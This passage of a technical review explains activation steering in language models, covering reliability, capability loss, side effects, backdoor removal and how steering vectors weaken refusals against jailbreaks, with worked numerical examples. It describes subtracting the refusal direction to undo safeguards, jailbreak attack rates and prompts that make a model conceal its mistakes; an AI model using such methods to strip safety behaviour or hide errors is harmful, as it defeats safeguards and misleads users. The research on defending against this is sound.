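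In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) made vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and identified two properties of the training data that predict whether a vector will be unreliable. One is how closely the training pairs agree, measured by the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final steering vector. In the earlier cheerfulness example, the differences (4, 5), (1, 2) and (4, 5) all have a similarity of at least 0.98 with their average, (3, 4). The differences (6, 0), (0, 8) and (3, 4) have the same average, but their similarities with it are 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Both sets give the same vector, but Braun's results suggest that behaviours with pairs like the second set are harder to steer reliably.

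The other predictor is how well the vector's direction separates the positive examples from the negative ones. Steering is less reliable if the two groups overlap heavily along that direction. An engineer can check both predictors before steering. They help to decide which behaviours suit a steering vector, but they don't identify the inputs on which it will fail.

Rewording the training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun compared seven types of prompt and found that the resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others. Braun concludes that some behaviours don't correspond well to any single direction.

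### Choosing a layer for each input

Another possible cause is that the best layer to steer varies with the input. Positive sentiment may involve good acting when a model rates a film and flavour when it rates a restaurant, and the model may process these concepts at different layers. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) tested every layer on each question in 13 sets of 1,000 questions. Using the best layer for each question, instead of the best single layer for the whole set, raised average steerability by 55 percent in Llama 2 7B Chat and by 86 percent in Qwen1.5-14B Chat. The best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers from that single layer in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen.

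These gains are an upper limit. Finding the best layer this way requires knowing which answer is desired and trying all 32 or 40 layers, and picking the highest of so many results will always look better than using one layer throughout. To make the idea practical, Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict the best layer from the text of the prompt. Its choices consistently outperformed a fixed layer, including on prompts unlike those in its training data. The network added less than a second per example, a delay that is minor for a long reply but significant for a short answer.

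### Test answers, free text and actions

Multiple-choice tests are convenient because the model only has to produce one letter, but they can overstate control. If steering raises m from −6 to −2, the slope is steep, but the probability of the desired answer only rises from 0.2 to 12 percent. The tests also can't detect whether a vector that produces the right letter would ruin the rest of the reply.

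*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) tested difference-of-means vectors on summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers, using 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The vectors could control topic, sentiment and reading difficulty. When the smallest Llama model summarized news articles with a neutral prompt, the average sentiment was −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. A prompt asking for an optimistic summary raised it to 0.27. Steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and to 0.79 at a strength of 2.

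Toxicity was much harder to induce. The vectors usually had no effect on it until their strength reached about 2, when text quality was already falling sharply. Braun and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the models' safety training. For every property, strengths above 2 caused invented facts and then repetition. Steering can therefore control free text, but it is useful only within a limited range of strengths, which a test of single letters would not reveal.

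Even a fluent answer may not reflect what the model will do. In their study of risk-taking, Kocielnik and colleagues found that vectors based on descriptions of personality changed the models' answers to questionnaires more than random directions did in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire. On risk-taking tasks, these vectors had a larger effect than random directions in none of 40 combinations. Vectors based on the models' own choices in those tasks changed behaviour in all 16 combinations but had no clear effect on the questionnaires.

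Vectors based on instructions for the task weakly affected both behaviour and questionnaire answers. Much of that effect came from wording. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed 12 directions associated with particular words, mostly about quantities, these vectors kept only 32 percent of their effect on behaviour, compared with 74 percent for vectors based on the models' own choices. Adding together a vector that changed behaviour and one that changed questionnaire answers moved both the same way in 91 percent of cases. Reversing the questionnaire vector usually made a model describe itself as cautious while taking more risks, or the opposite.

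The studies of individual inputs by Tan, Braun and Gadgil use questions from a collection that tests for personality traits and for behaviours that could make AI dangerous. The model only chooses between two written answers, so the questions mostly measure what it reports about itself. How reliably a vector works on these questions may therefore not predict how much it changes the corresponding behaviour.

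### When each method has the advantage

Prompting needs no training examples and no access to the model's activations, and it copes well with long inputs. Bao and colleagues tested three models on maths questions with prompts of about 1,000 tokens. For including a concept in the answer, prompting scored 1.03, 1.33 and 1.47, while their four-position vectors scored 0.39, 0.58 and 1.08. Vectors added at every position also scored lower than prompting. Steering saves the space a prompt would occupy, but it didn't provide better control in this test.

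A clearer advantage of steering is that developers can adjust its strength continuously. In the summaries, sentiment rose steadily with α, whereas a developer whose prompt is too weak has to rewrite it without knowing how much the effect will change. But the adjustment is not fully precise, because in AxBench more strength always made replies less relevant and, in earlier layers, eventually weakened the concept too.

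Steering can also work when a model is poor at following instructions. Braun and colleagues found that steering gave stronger control than prompting in small models, but the two were about equal in larger ones. Some behaviours may be hard to get by prompting, even in a capable model. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that prompting beat its method on AxBench, but the method did better on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models tested. Prompting seems strongest when the aim is to make the model mention a topic, which is most of what AxBench measures.

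Developers can combine steering with prompting. Braun and colleagues found that steering Gemma 3 12B at a strength of 0.5 with a suitable prompt changed sentiment as much as steering at about 1.5 without one. The lower strength was well below the level that damaged the text. On the IFEval instructions, Heyman and Vandeputte found that adding a single-layer version of PSR to the prompt raised accuracy from 72.5 to 89.8 percent in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and from 85.7 to 93.1 percent in Gemma 2 9B. Coherence fell by 2.4 points in Phi-3-mini and 0.2 in Gemma 2 9B.

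## Measurements of lost ability and unintended behaviour

A steering vector that makes a model more honest may also make it worse at arithmetic or more repetitive. Stronger steering generally causes more damage. The amount of damage researchers find depends heavily on what they measure, because edits that ruin a model's writing barely change its scores on some common benchmarks.

### Ways to measure damage

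The most common check is to run standard benchmarks with and without steering. MMLU tests academic knowledge, ARC-Challenge tests school science, and HellaSwag tests whether the model can pick the best continuation of a passage. In all three, the model only has to choose among given options. GSM8K is more demanding because the model must write out the solution to a math problem.

Researchers use perplexity in two ways. They can measure the steered model's perplexity on ordinary text, which rises as its predictions get worse. They can also measure the unsteered model's perplexity on the steered model's replies, which rises as the replies become more unusual. The second measure can miss repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

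A judge model can also rate coherence. Herbster and colleagues used one that rated fluency, structure, grammar and relevance from 0 to 100, so a well-written answer with a wrong fact could still score highly. They tracked repetition separately by counting sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn of the conversation.

None of these measures detects changes in other behaviours, as when a vector for brevity also makes the model less likely to express doubt. To find such effects, researchers have to rate the steered replies on behaviours they didn't intend to change.

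### Behaviour gained within a limit on lost ability

In *How Far Can You Steer?* (November 2026), Raj chose steering strengths under an explicit limit on lost ability. The study used contrastive activation addition on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, steering each of the seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues had tested both up and down, for a total of 56 cases.

For each case, Raj first chose the layer where steering changed the behaviour most. Raj then chose the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag by more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. To be cautious, the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval had to stay within the limit. If no strength qualified, the choice was zero. Raj then fixed these settings and tested them on new questions:

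| Permitted loss | Cases with steering | Behaviour still changed | Abilities still within limit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | – | – | 43 (76.8%) |

Across all the selected settings, steering moved the probability of the intended answer by 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on new ones. Random directions had almost no effect, even when Raj scaled them to disturb predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering directions did.

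The low success rate at the 1-point limit is partly due to the size of the tests, as Raj acknowledges. If steering changes whether the answer is correct on more than about 4 percent of the 1,500 questions, the confidence interval extends more than 1 point below the average, so the setting fails even if its gains and losses cancel out. For the 3-point limit, the threshold is about 35 percent.

Raj also tested the 3-point settings on abilities the limit didn't cover. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.2 points, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6 percent. The perplexity increase had a rank correlation of 0.82 with steering strength. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions per model, so the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, but the average is large enough to be a concern.

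The larger loss in mathematics may occur because small errors accumulate in a written solution. If steering caused a fatal mistake at one token in 1,000, a 200-token solution would fail about 18 percent of the time, while a one-letter answer would hardly ever fail.

Written replies also exposed problems with the behaviours themselves. Raj collected replies to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours and had GPT-5.6 Sol rate them from 0 to 4:

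| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Hallucination, meaning invented facts, increased slightly whether Raj added or subtracted the vector, perhaps because disturbing the activations in either direction makes a model less accurate.

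In 12 of 288 comparisons, a reply hadn't ended after 4,096 tokens. All 12 involved Llama 3.1 8B, seven with the refusal vector subtracted and five with the hallucination vector added. Raj removed these comparisons before the judge rated the replies, so the ratings leave out some of the worst failures.

### Why utility falls as strength rises

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, tried to separate a model's preference for a concept from its ability to give a valid answer at all. They took pairs of answers to the same question, one expressing the concept and one expressing its opposite, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. If P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers, then:

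preference = log (P₊ / P₋)

utility = log [(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

Suppose that before steering, the model gives the positive review a probability of 10 percent and the negative one 30 percent. Steering changes these to 18 and 2 percent. Preference rises from −1.1 to 2.2 because the positive review is now nine times as likely as the negative one. But the total probability of the two reviews falls from 40 to 20 percent, so utility drops from −0.4 to −1.4.

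This definition of utility counts any other answer as a failure, so a steered model that writes an equally good review in different words loses utility. The measure is useful for tracking one model as the steering strength changes, but it probably overstates the damage a reader would notice.

Xu, Wu and colleagues measured preference and utility in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B at different steering strengths. Preference rose almost linearly at low strengths, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions before levelling off. They found similar curves when they scaled the changes made by low-rank adapters or by fine-tuning part of the weights, so this trade-off isn't unique to steering vectors.

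Their explanation is that training leaves a model's activations in a limited region of activation space, called a manifold, and that the later layers learn to process only activations from around there. A small push keeps a hidden state close to this region, while a large one moves it to a place where the later layers no longer work reliably. They describe the loss of reliability with a factor D, which is at most 1:

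D(α) = [1 + (α − α₀)² / L]^(−p)

preference = (s · α + c) · D(α) + b

utility = u · D(α) + d

Here α₀ is the strength at which the steered state is closest to the region, L and p control how quickly reliability falls, and the other letters are constants. Steering changes preference directly, through s · α, but changes utility only through D.

For example, let α₀, b, c and d be 0, s and p be 1, L be 4 and u be 5:

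| α | D | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

Increasing the strength from zero to one produces most of the possible gain in preference but reduces utility by a fifth. Increasing it from one to two adds little preference and reduces utility more. Above two, both preference and utility fall.

The curves fit the measurements closely, usually explaining more than 95 percent of the variation. However, the preference formula has nine adjustable constants, because α₀, L and p can differ between positive and negative strengths, and a curve this flexible could fit many smooth shapes. The distance from the manifold is also inferred from the outputs rather than measured in the activations. Normalisation could instead explain part of the pattern. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that a very strong vector drowns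 out the prompt, which would also make utility fall and then level off.

Xu, Wu and colleagues used their analysis to design a training method, SPLIT. It trains the vector to keep both answers in each pair likely, while favouring the one with the concept by a set margin. On ten AxBench concepts, SPLIT vectors scored 1.65 out of 2 on both models. This was slightly better than RePS, an earlier method that also trains on pairs of answers, whose vectors scored 1.56 on Gemma and 1.64 on Qwen. The difference-of-means vectors scored 1.06 on Gemma and 1.00 on Qwen.

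### Effects on other behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each behaviour changed many others. Their list of 67 behaviours ranged from explaining code to handling borderline harmful requests. They used difference-of-means vectors on Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept the 47 to 52 vectors per model that reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change.

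They steered with each vector at five strengths, within the range where the text didn't degenerate. At each strength, they collected four replies to each of up to 96 prompts. A judge model rated every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. They measured the effect of one behaviour's vector on another behaviour as the slope of the second behaviour's ratings against steering strength.

Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 per vector. The typical significant effect changed the rating by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the whole range of strengths, compared with about 0.007 points for random directions. About 64 percent of the variation followed a single pattern, in which vectors that made replies more elaborate increased both initiative and depth of explanation, and vectors that made them terser reduced both.

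The effects were often one-sided or contradictory. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 percent had opposite signs like this.

Researchers sometimes use the cosine similarity between two steering vectors, A and B, to predict whether steering with one will affect the behaviour the other targets. Because this measure is the same in both directions, it can't predict when A's effect on B's behaviour is the opposite of B's effect on A's. Ong and colleagues found that cosine similarity explained at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects, and the best of several variants explained 23 percent. Similarity to the refusal direction also didn't predict whether a vector would increase refusal.

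Raj found a similar result with seven behaviours. The cosine similarity between two vectors had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with one vector's effect on the behaviour the other was meant to control. When signs were ignored, the correlation was 0.04, so similarity was almost useless for predicting the size of the effect.

Ong and colleagues' alternative treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. It represents the first by its steering vector v and the second by a linear probe r, which they train to predict the judge's rating from a later layer's activations. A matrix W, also learned from unsteered text, predicts how an activation at the steering layer will look at that later layer. The forecast is:

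side effect = (W · v) · r

This means that steering towards one behaviour can increase a second, while steering towards the second reduces the first. For example, suppose W leaves vectors unchanged, and that thoroughness has the steering vector (1, 0) and the probe (1, −0.5), while uncertainty has the steering vector (0, 1) and the probe (0.5, 1). Steering towards thoroughness then raises uncertainty by 0.5, but steering towards uncertainty lowers thoroughness by 0.5. The cosine similarity between the two steering vectors is zero, which would suggest no effect in either direction.

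Learning W and the probes took at most about 2,000 unsteered replies per model, while the full measurement took about 128,000 steered replies. The method got the direction right for 68 to 78 percent of the side effects it predicted to be largest, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction.

The forecasts were less successful at ranking side effects by size. Their rank correlation with the measured effects was between 0.27 and 0.39, which was better than for cosine similarity but far below the 0.79 to 0.91 between repeated measurements. The size of an effect depended mostly on how easily the affected behaviour changed under any steering. These results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise well. The forecasts could help an engineer decide what to test first, but they got the direction of the effect wrong in about a quarter of cases,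 so the tests are still necessary.

All the measurements depend on a judge model. Its judgements closely matched those of a second judge model, but blind human ratings matched its ordering on only four of 15 main behaviours.

Most effects changed roughly linearly with strength over the range that Ong and colleagues used. This suggests that vectors like Hewitt's, which produce different behaviours at different strengths, are unusual among difference-of-means vectors at moderate strength.

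### Acting only on tokens past a boundary

Herbster and colleagues' two threshold methods leave a hidden state unchanged if it already shows the intended behaviour. Both use a classifier that separates honest from dishonest replies, or compassionate from dismissive ones. If a token's hidden state is on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary, one method moves it to a fixed target value along the steering direction, and the other reflects it across the boundary.

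In the earlier cheerfulness example, gloomy texts averaged 2.2 units along the steering direction and cheerful ones 7.2. With a boundary halfway between, at 4.7, the methods would change three hidden states as follows:

| Original value | Fixed vector, α = 1 | Move to target | Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| 4.5 | 9.5 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| 6.0 | 11.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The fixed vector pushes the last two far beyond the cheerful average. Reflection makes only a small change to a state near the boundary.

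To test the methods, Herbster and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B system prompts that told it to conceal its mistakes or to dismiss users' distress, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. A judge model rated the replies from 0 to 100:

| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Bad system prompt | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
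| Bad prompt, fixed vector | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Bad prompt, move to target | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Bad prompt, reflect | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

On these ratings, the threshold methods had no clear advantage for honesty. But at the same settings, the fixed vector lowered scores on MMLU and two benchmarks of general helpfulness, while reflection preserved them best. In longer conversations, the fixed vector also caused the most repetition and reflection the least. Reflection steered more gently, restoring less honesty than the other two methods, which partly explains why it preserved performance better.

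Moving activations to a target preserved ability in most cases, but not when steering Llama towards honesty. The activations for ordinary benchmark questions lay near or below the honesty boundary, so the method steered them as if they were dishonest. A threshold therefore protects unrelated tasks only if their activations fall on the side that the method leaves unchanged, and an engineer can check this in advance.

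Another option is to steer only part of the text. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) subtracts a vector only from text that an AI agent receives from tools. Five models kept 93 to 100 percent of their ordinary utility, though performance fell more on some tasks that required reasoning about the steered text.

### Choosing the least disruptive change

There are many ways to move a hidden state until it has a given similarity to the steering direction, and some may disturb other features less. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, search for the least damaging one. Their method, COAST, keeps the length of the hidden state and its required similarity to the steering direction fixed, then minimises:

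damage = (x − h)ᵀ · Σ · (x − h)

Here h is the original hidden state, x is the steered one, and Σ is a matrix that gives the average squared value of activations on ordinary text along each direction. If that average is 9 along one direction and 1 along another, the same change counts nine times as much along the first. The reasoning is that directions with large values carry features the model uses often, so disturbing them does more harm.

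Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by steering four chat models to comply with harmful requests and measuring the models' accuracy on six small benchmarks. At the same rate of compliance, models steered with COAST were up to 20 percent more accurate than models steered by adding a fixed vector. They also found that their damage measure correlated negatively with accuracy on each benchmark, more strongly than −0.9.

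The comparison with plain rotation is more revealing. Rotation also keeps the hidden state's length, but it treats a change in any direction as equally costly. These are the average accuracies over a range of steering strengths:

| Model | All six, rotation | All six, COAST | GSM8K, rotation | GSM8K, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.95% | 65.70% | 67.65% | 68.80% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.10% | 60.43% | 60.29% | 62.57% |
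| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.41% | 71.39% | 61.74% | 62.03% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.88% | 72.17% | 83.39% | 85.21% |

Overall accuracy was almost the same, so most of COAST's advantage over a fixed vector probably comes from preserving the length of the hidden state. COAST still scored slightly higher on mathematics in all four models, although each benchmark had only 100 questions.

It is also unclear whether Σ penalises the right directions. In the manifold account, moving along directions in which activations normally vary a lot should be fairly safe, because the hidden state stays within the familiar region. But COAST penalises many of those directions most heavily. The strong correlation with accuracy doesn't settle this, because it is calculated across settings of different strengths, and almost any measure of distance would rise as steering gets stronger.

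### Protecting attention

Steering can also make a model attend to the wrong parts of the text. *Don't Lose Focus* studies this in a kind of steering that adds a vector r to the queries in attention, where the effect has a simple form. If λ is the steering strength and d is the number of entries in a query, steering multiplies the attention odds between two earlier tokens by:

exp[λ · r · (k₁ − k₂) / √d]

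Suppose a question about a contract depends on one date, and an attention head gives that date 80 percent of its attention. If steering lowers the date's score by 1 relative to all the other tokens, the date's share of attention falls to about 60 percent.

In the study's sample of ordinary tasks, an attention head typically placed 80 percent of its attention on fewer than 30 of about 250 tokens. Steering often moved attention away from these tokens, and more so at higher strengths.

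Preventing all such shifts in attention didn't work. Removing the parts of the steering vector that lay along the main directions in which keys differ, which accounted for only 20 percent of the keys' variation, eliminated most of the steering effect. The study's method, SKOP, removes only the parts that move attention from important tokens to unimportant ones, and only in the attention heads most prone to this. It kept more than 95 percent of the steering effect and reduced the loss of utility by a factor of five to seven.

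This result may not carry over to ordinary steering vectors, which change keys, values and feedforward parts as well as queries. When Cheng and colleagues froze the attention pattern, most of the effect of refusal steering remained. This suggests ordinary steering could work without much of the shift in attention, but they didn't test whether preventing the shift would also preserve the model's other abilities.

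### A test on models with backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about altered models that individuals upload to public websites, where users cannot easily check for a backdoor.

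Anthropic had used six questions to make probes for detecting backdoored models. A steering direction built from the same questions worked no better than random directions. This is another case where a direction that helps to detect a behaviour doesn't help to control it. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user worried about an unknown backdoor wouldn't know the trigger. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking the models.

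Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks could miss the damage to written answers. Without checking those answers, researchers could mistake an intervention that merely broke the model for a successful removal.

### What too strong a logit bias does

An excessive logit bias causes a different kind of damage. It leaves the hidden states for the existing text unchanged, so the model can still find the relevant date in a contract or work out the next step of a sum, but the bias can override that result when the software picks a token.

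A fixed bias usually damages text by causing repetition. Suppose "wonderful" has a probability of 0.1 percent at a typical step. A bias of 3 raises this to 2 percent, a bias of 5 to 13 percent, and a bias of 7 to 52 percent. Because the bias applies at every step, about half of the text would consist of that word at a bias of 7, unless the model's own predictions changed enough to offset it. A weaker bias is more likely to produce an occasional word that doesn't fit the sentence. In SWAI's test of reading level, accuracy also fell when the boost became too strong.

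The errors can still spread because the model predicts later words from the text so far, including any badly chosen word. For example, one wrong digit can ruin a calculation.

Multiple-choice benchmarks are especially poor at detecting damage from a logit bias. If a benchmark compares the scores of the letters A to D, and the bias treats those four tokens equally, the model's answers can't change. A developer could add 20 to the logit of "wonderful", making the model almost useless for writing, and get the same MMLU score. Tests of a logit bias therefore need to include written answers.

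Like the threshold methods inside the network, the output filters in SWAI and LogitTilt limit where the edit can act. They prevent the most obviously misplaced words, but they don't stop a plausible word from appearing too often.

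## Adversarial tests: steering and resistance to misuse

Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests, but users can sometimes get around this with a jailbreak, a prompt written to disguise the request or persuade the model to answer. Researchers measure a model's resistance by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Steering with a vector made for another purpose might raise this rate by helping jailbreaks succeed, while steering towards refusal might lower it by blocking them.

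### Safety that held only on ordinary prompts

Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested whether steering changes only the behaviour it targets, a property they call specificity. They distinguish three kinds:

- General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays the same. A vector that stops a model from refusing harmless requests should leave it refusing harmful ones.
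- Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also survives unfamiliar or adversarial prompts.

They reviewed 12 earlier papers on steering and found that none had tested the third kind.

In their main experiment, they tried to reduce over-refusal, where a model rejects a harmless request that sounds dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They steered four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters using five methods: a difference of means, a linear probe, two kinds of trained vector, and partial orthogonalisation. The last method removes from the over-refusal direction any component that lies along the direction for genuine refusals. The other four methods also had some protection against weakening genuine refusals, because their training examples included harmful requests that the model should refuse.

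To test robustness, Goyal and Daumé III put each of 25 published jailbreak prompts in front of 100 harmful requests. Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful content, judged the replies. These are the results before and after steering with a difference of means:

| Model | Harmless-sounding requests answered | Safe replies to plain harmful requests | Safe replies to jailbreaks |
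|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

All five methods made all four models less safe against jailbreaks, by 5 to 30 percentage points. Partial orthogonalisation made Llama 3.1 8B 25 points less safe, even though it is meant to preserve genuine refusals. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K mostly changed little, so a developer who checked only those benchmarks and some plain harmful requests would probably have approved most of the vectors.

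In Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states, harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. This may explain why a vector that makes the model more willing to answer borderline harmless requests can also make it more willing to answer disguised harmful ones.

Goyal and Daumé III found a similar pattern in a second experiment unrelated to refusal. They steered models to trust a supplied document when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. The models still answered well without a document, but became easier to mislead with an irrelevant one.

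### Trait vectors and the refusal direction

Reducing over-refusal means changing refusal, so some loss of safety is unsurprising. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for traits with no obvious connection to refusal, such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness. They made the vectors by contrastive activation addition and applied them to six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The tests used 100 harmful requests, both alone and with two simple jailbreak templates.

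Steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 points without a jailbreak, but often by more than 30 points with one, where the changes ranged from a fall of 50 to a rise of 57. The effect of steering toward a trait was hard to predict from the trait's meaning. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect of a more compliant model, but a vector for coordinating with other AIs made them less successful.

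Li and colleagues explain these effects by the vectors' overlap with the refusal direction, which they compute as Arditi and colleagues did in 2024:

r = average h on harmful requests − average h on harmless requests

Researchers record the hidden state h at the last token of the prompt, compute a refusal direction r at many layers, and keep the r that best controls refusal on separate examples. Adding r makes a model refuse more often. Steering can also make open-weight models refuse less, so anyone who runs such a model can weaken its safeguards. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training a model to refuse with more varied opening phrases can make its safeguards harder to weaken this way.

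A trait vector can interfere with refusal. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, the refusal direction is (0, 1), and the model refuses when the second number is above 3. Adding the trait vector v = (4, −1) mostly changes the first number, but it also lowers the second by 1, which can stop the model from refusing. The cosine similarity between v and the refusal direction is −0.24.

- A plain harmful request has the hidden state (1, 6). Adding v gives (5, 5), and the model still refuses.
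- The same request in a jailbreak has the hidden state (1, 3.5). Adding v gives (5, 2.5), and the model answers.

Plain requests are far enough above the threshold to stay above it after the change, while jailbreaks are already close to it. This would explain why tests with plain requests can miss the damage.

The measurements fit this account well in most models. For each vector, Li and colleagues calculated how much the attack success rate rose per unit of steering strength. In five of the six models, the correlation between this increase and the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction was between −0.92 and −0.95. In Qwen2.5-3B, it was 0.15. These figures come from the jailbreak template that showed the clearest effect.

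The overlap also predicted refusals of harmless requests. In the Qwen models, a vector pointing against refusal reduced these refusals, and one pointing towards refusal sharply increased them.

The overlap predicts the harm well but accounts for only a small part of it. In the example, removing the overlap is enough: subtracting the component along (0, 1) turns v into (4, 0), and the jailbroken request stays at 3.5, above the threshold. But when Li and colleagues did this to their vectors, the average change in attack success shrank by only 11 to 25 percent, depending on the model.

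They suggest two reasons. Refusal may depend on several directions, and later layers may turn a harmless-looking vector into one that affects refusal. To illustrate the first, suppose the model in the example actually refuses when the second number minus 0.2 times the first is above 3. The jailbroken request (1, 3.5) scores 3.3, so the model refuses. Adding the cleaned vector (4, 0) gives (5, 3.5), which scores 2.5, so the model answers.

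### Learning which part to remove

In August, two of the same researchers returned to the problem in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026). They search for the harmful direction instead of assuming it is the refusal direction, then subtract the steering vector's component along the direction they find.

In the example, the right direction to remove is parallel to (−0.2, 1). Removing it turns v into about (3.65, 0.73), which keeps most of the change in the first number and leaves the jailbroken request's score at 3.3.

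Their method finds the direction by gradient descent. The main goal is to make the steered model at least as likely to refuse harmful requests as the unsteered one. Two constraints limit the search: the corrected vector must have nearly the same effect on the target behaviour as the original, and it must not increase refusals of harmless requests. The method estimates refusal from the probabilities of a few tokens, such as "I" and "cannot", over the first four tokens of a reply. (Li and Kasneci call it CAST, but it is unrelated to the conditional steering method of that name.)

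They tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness on plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak. These are the attack success rates at a steering strength of 1, averaged over behaviours and attacks, with the worst combination in brackets:

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
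| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

The correction also worked on three kinds of jailbreak that the training had not included. With the corrected vectors, no attack's success rate rose more than 4.6 points above the unsteered level at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. The original vectors had raised some rates by more than 40 points.

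The corrected vectors kept most or all of the intended effect. Their effect on the target behaviour was 105 percent of the originals' in Qwen2.5-7B, 113 percent in Llama, and 88 percent in Qwen2.5-14B.

The correction added few needless refusals, and almost none on ordinary instructions. On XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, it raised refusals by up to 4.2 points compared with the original vector. Some of that increase only undid an effect of the original vectors, which had made Llama refuse fewer of these questions. Compared with no steering, the largest increase was 3.2 points.

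This result depended on the constraints. For the corrigibility vector in Llama, needless refusals rose by 13 points without the limit on them and by 50 points without either constraint. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, removing two directions instead of one also blocked more attacks but more than halved the vector's intended effect.

Li and Kasneci conclude that a vector's safety cost is largely separable from its useful effect. The results for the Qwen models suggest that the correction does more than remove the harmful part, because the attack success rate fell below its original level instead of just returning to it. The training goal rewards extra refusals, so the corrected vectors probably push towards refusal as well as towards the trait.

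### A push that leaves harmless prompts alone

To strengthen refusals without affecting harmless requests, conditional steering relies on a threshold. *AlphaSteer* replaces the threshold with a matrix that computes a different vector for each hidden state:

h' = h + λ · M · P · h

Here λ is the steering strength. P removes everything that resembles harmless prompts, and M turns what remains into a push towards refusal. The method builds them in three steps:

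1. Record hidden states at the last token of many harmless prompts, and find the directions along which these states have almost no component. Together, these directions form an approximate null space.
2. Make P the matrix that keeps only the part of a hidden state in that null space. For a typical harmless prompt, P · h is then close to zero, and so is the push.
3. Choose M by least squares, so that M · P · h is as close as possible to the refusal direction for a set of harmful prompts.

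Suppose the second number is zero for every harmless prompt, as in (5, 0) and (−3, 0). P then sets the first number to zero and keeps the second. If M doubles what is left and λ is 1, harmless prompts don't move. A jailbreak at (1, 2.5), whose second number is just below the refusal threshold of 3, moves to (1, 7.5), and the model refuses.

The further a prompt lies outside the harmless region, the larger the push, so an unusual but harmless prompt can be pushed too. The model still answers a prompt that moves from (4, 0.5) to (4, 1.5), but it refuses one that moves from (4, 1.2) to (4, 3.6).

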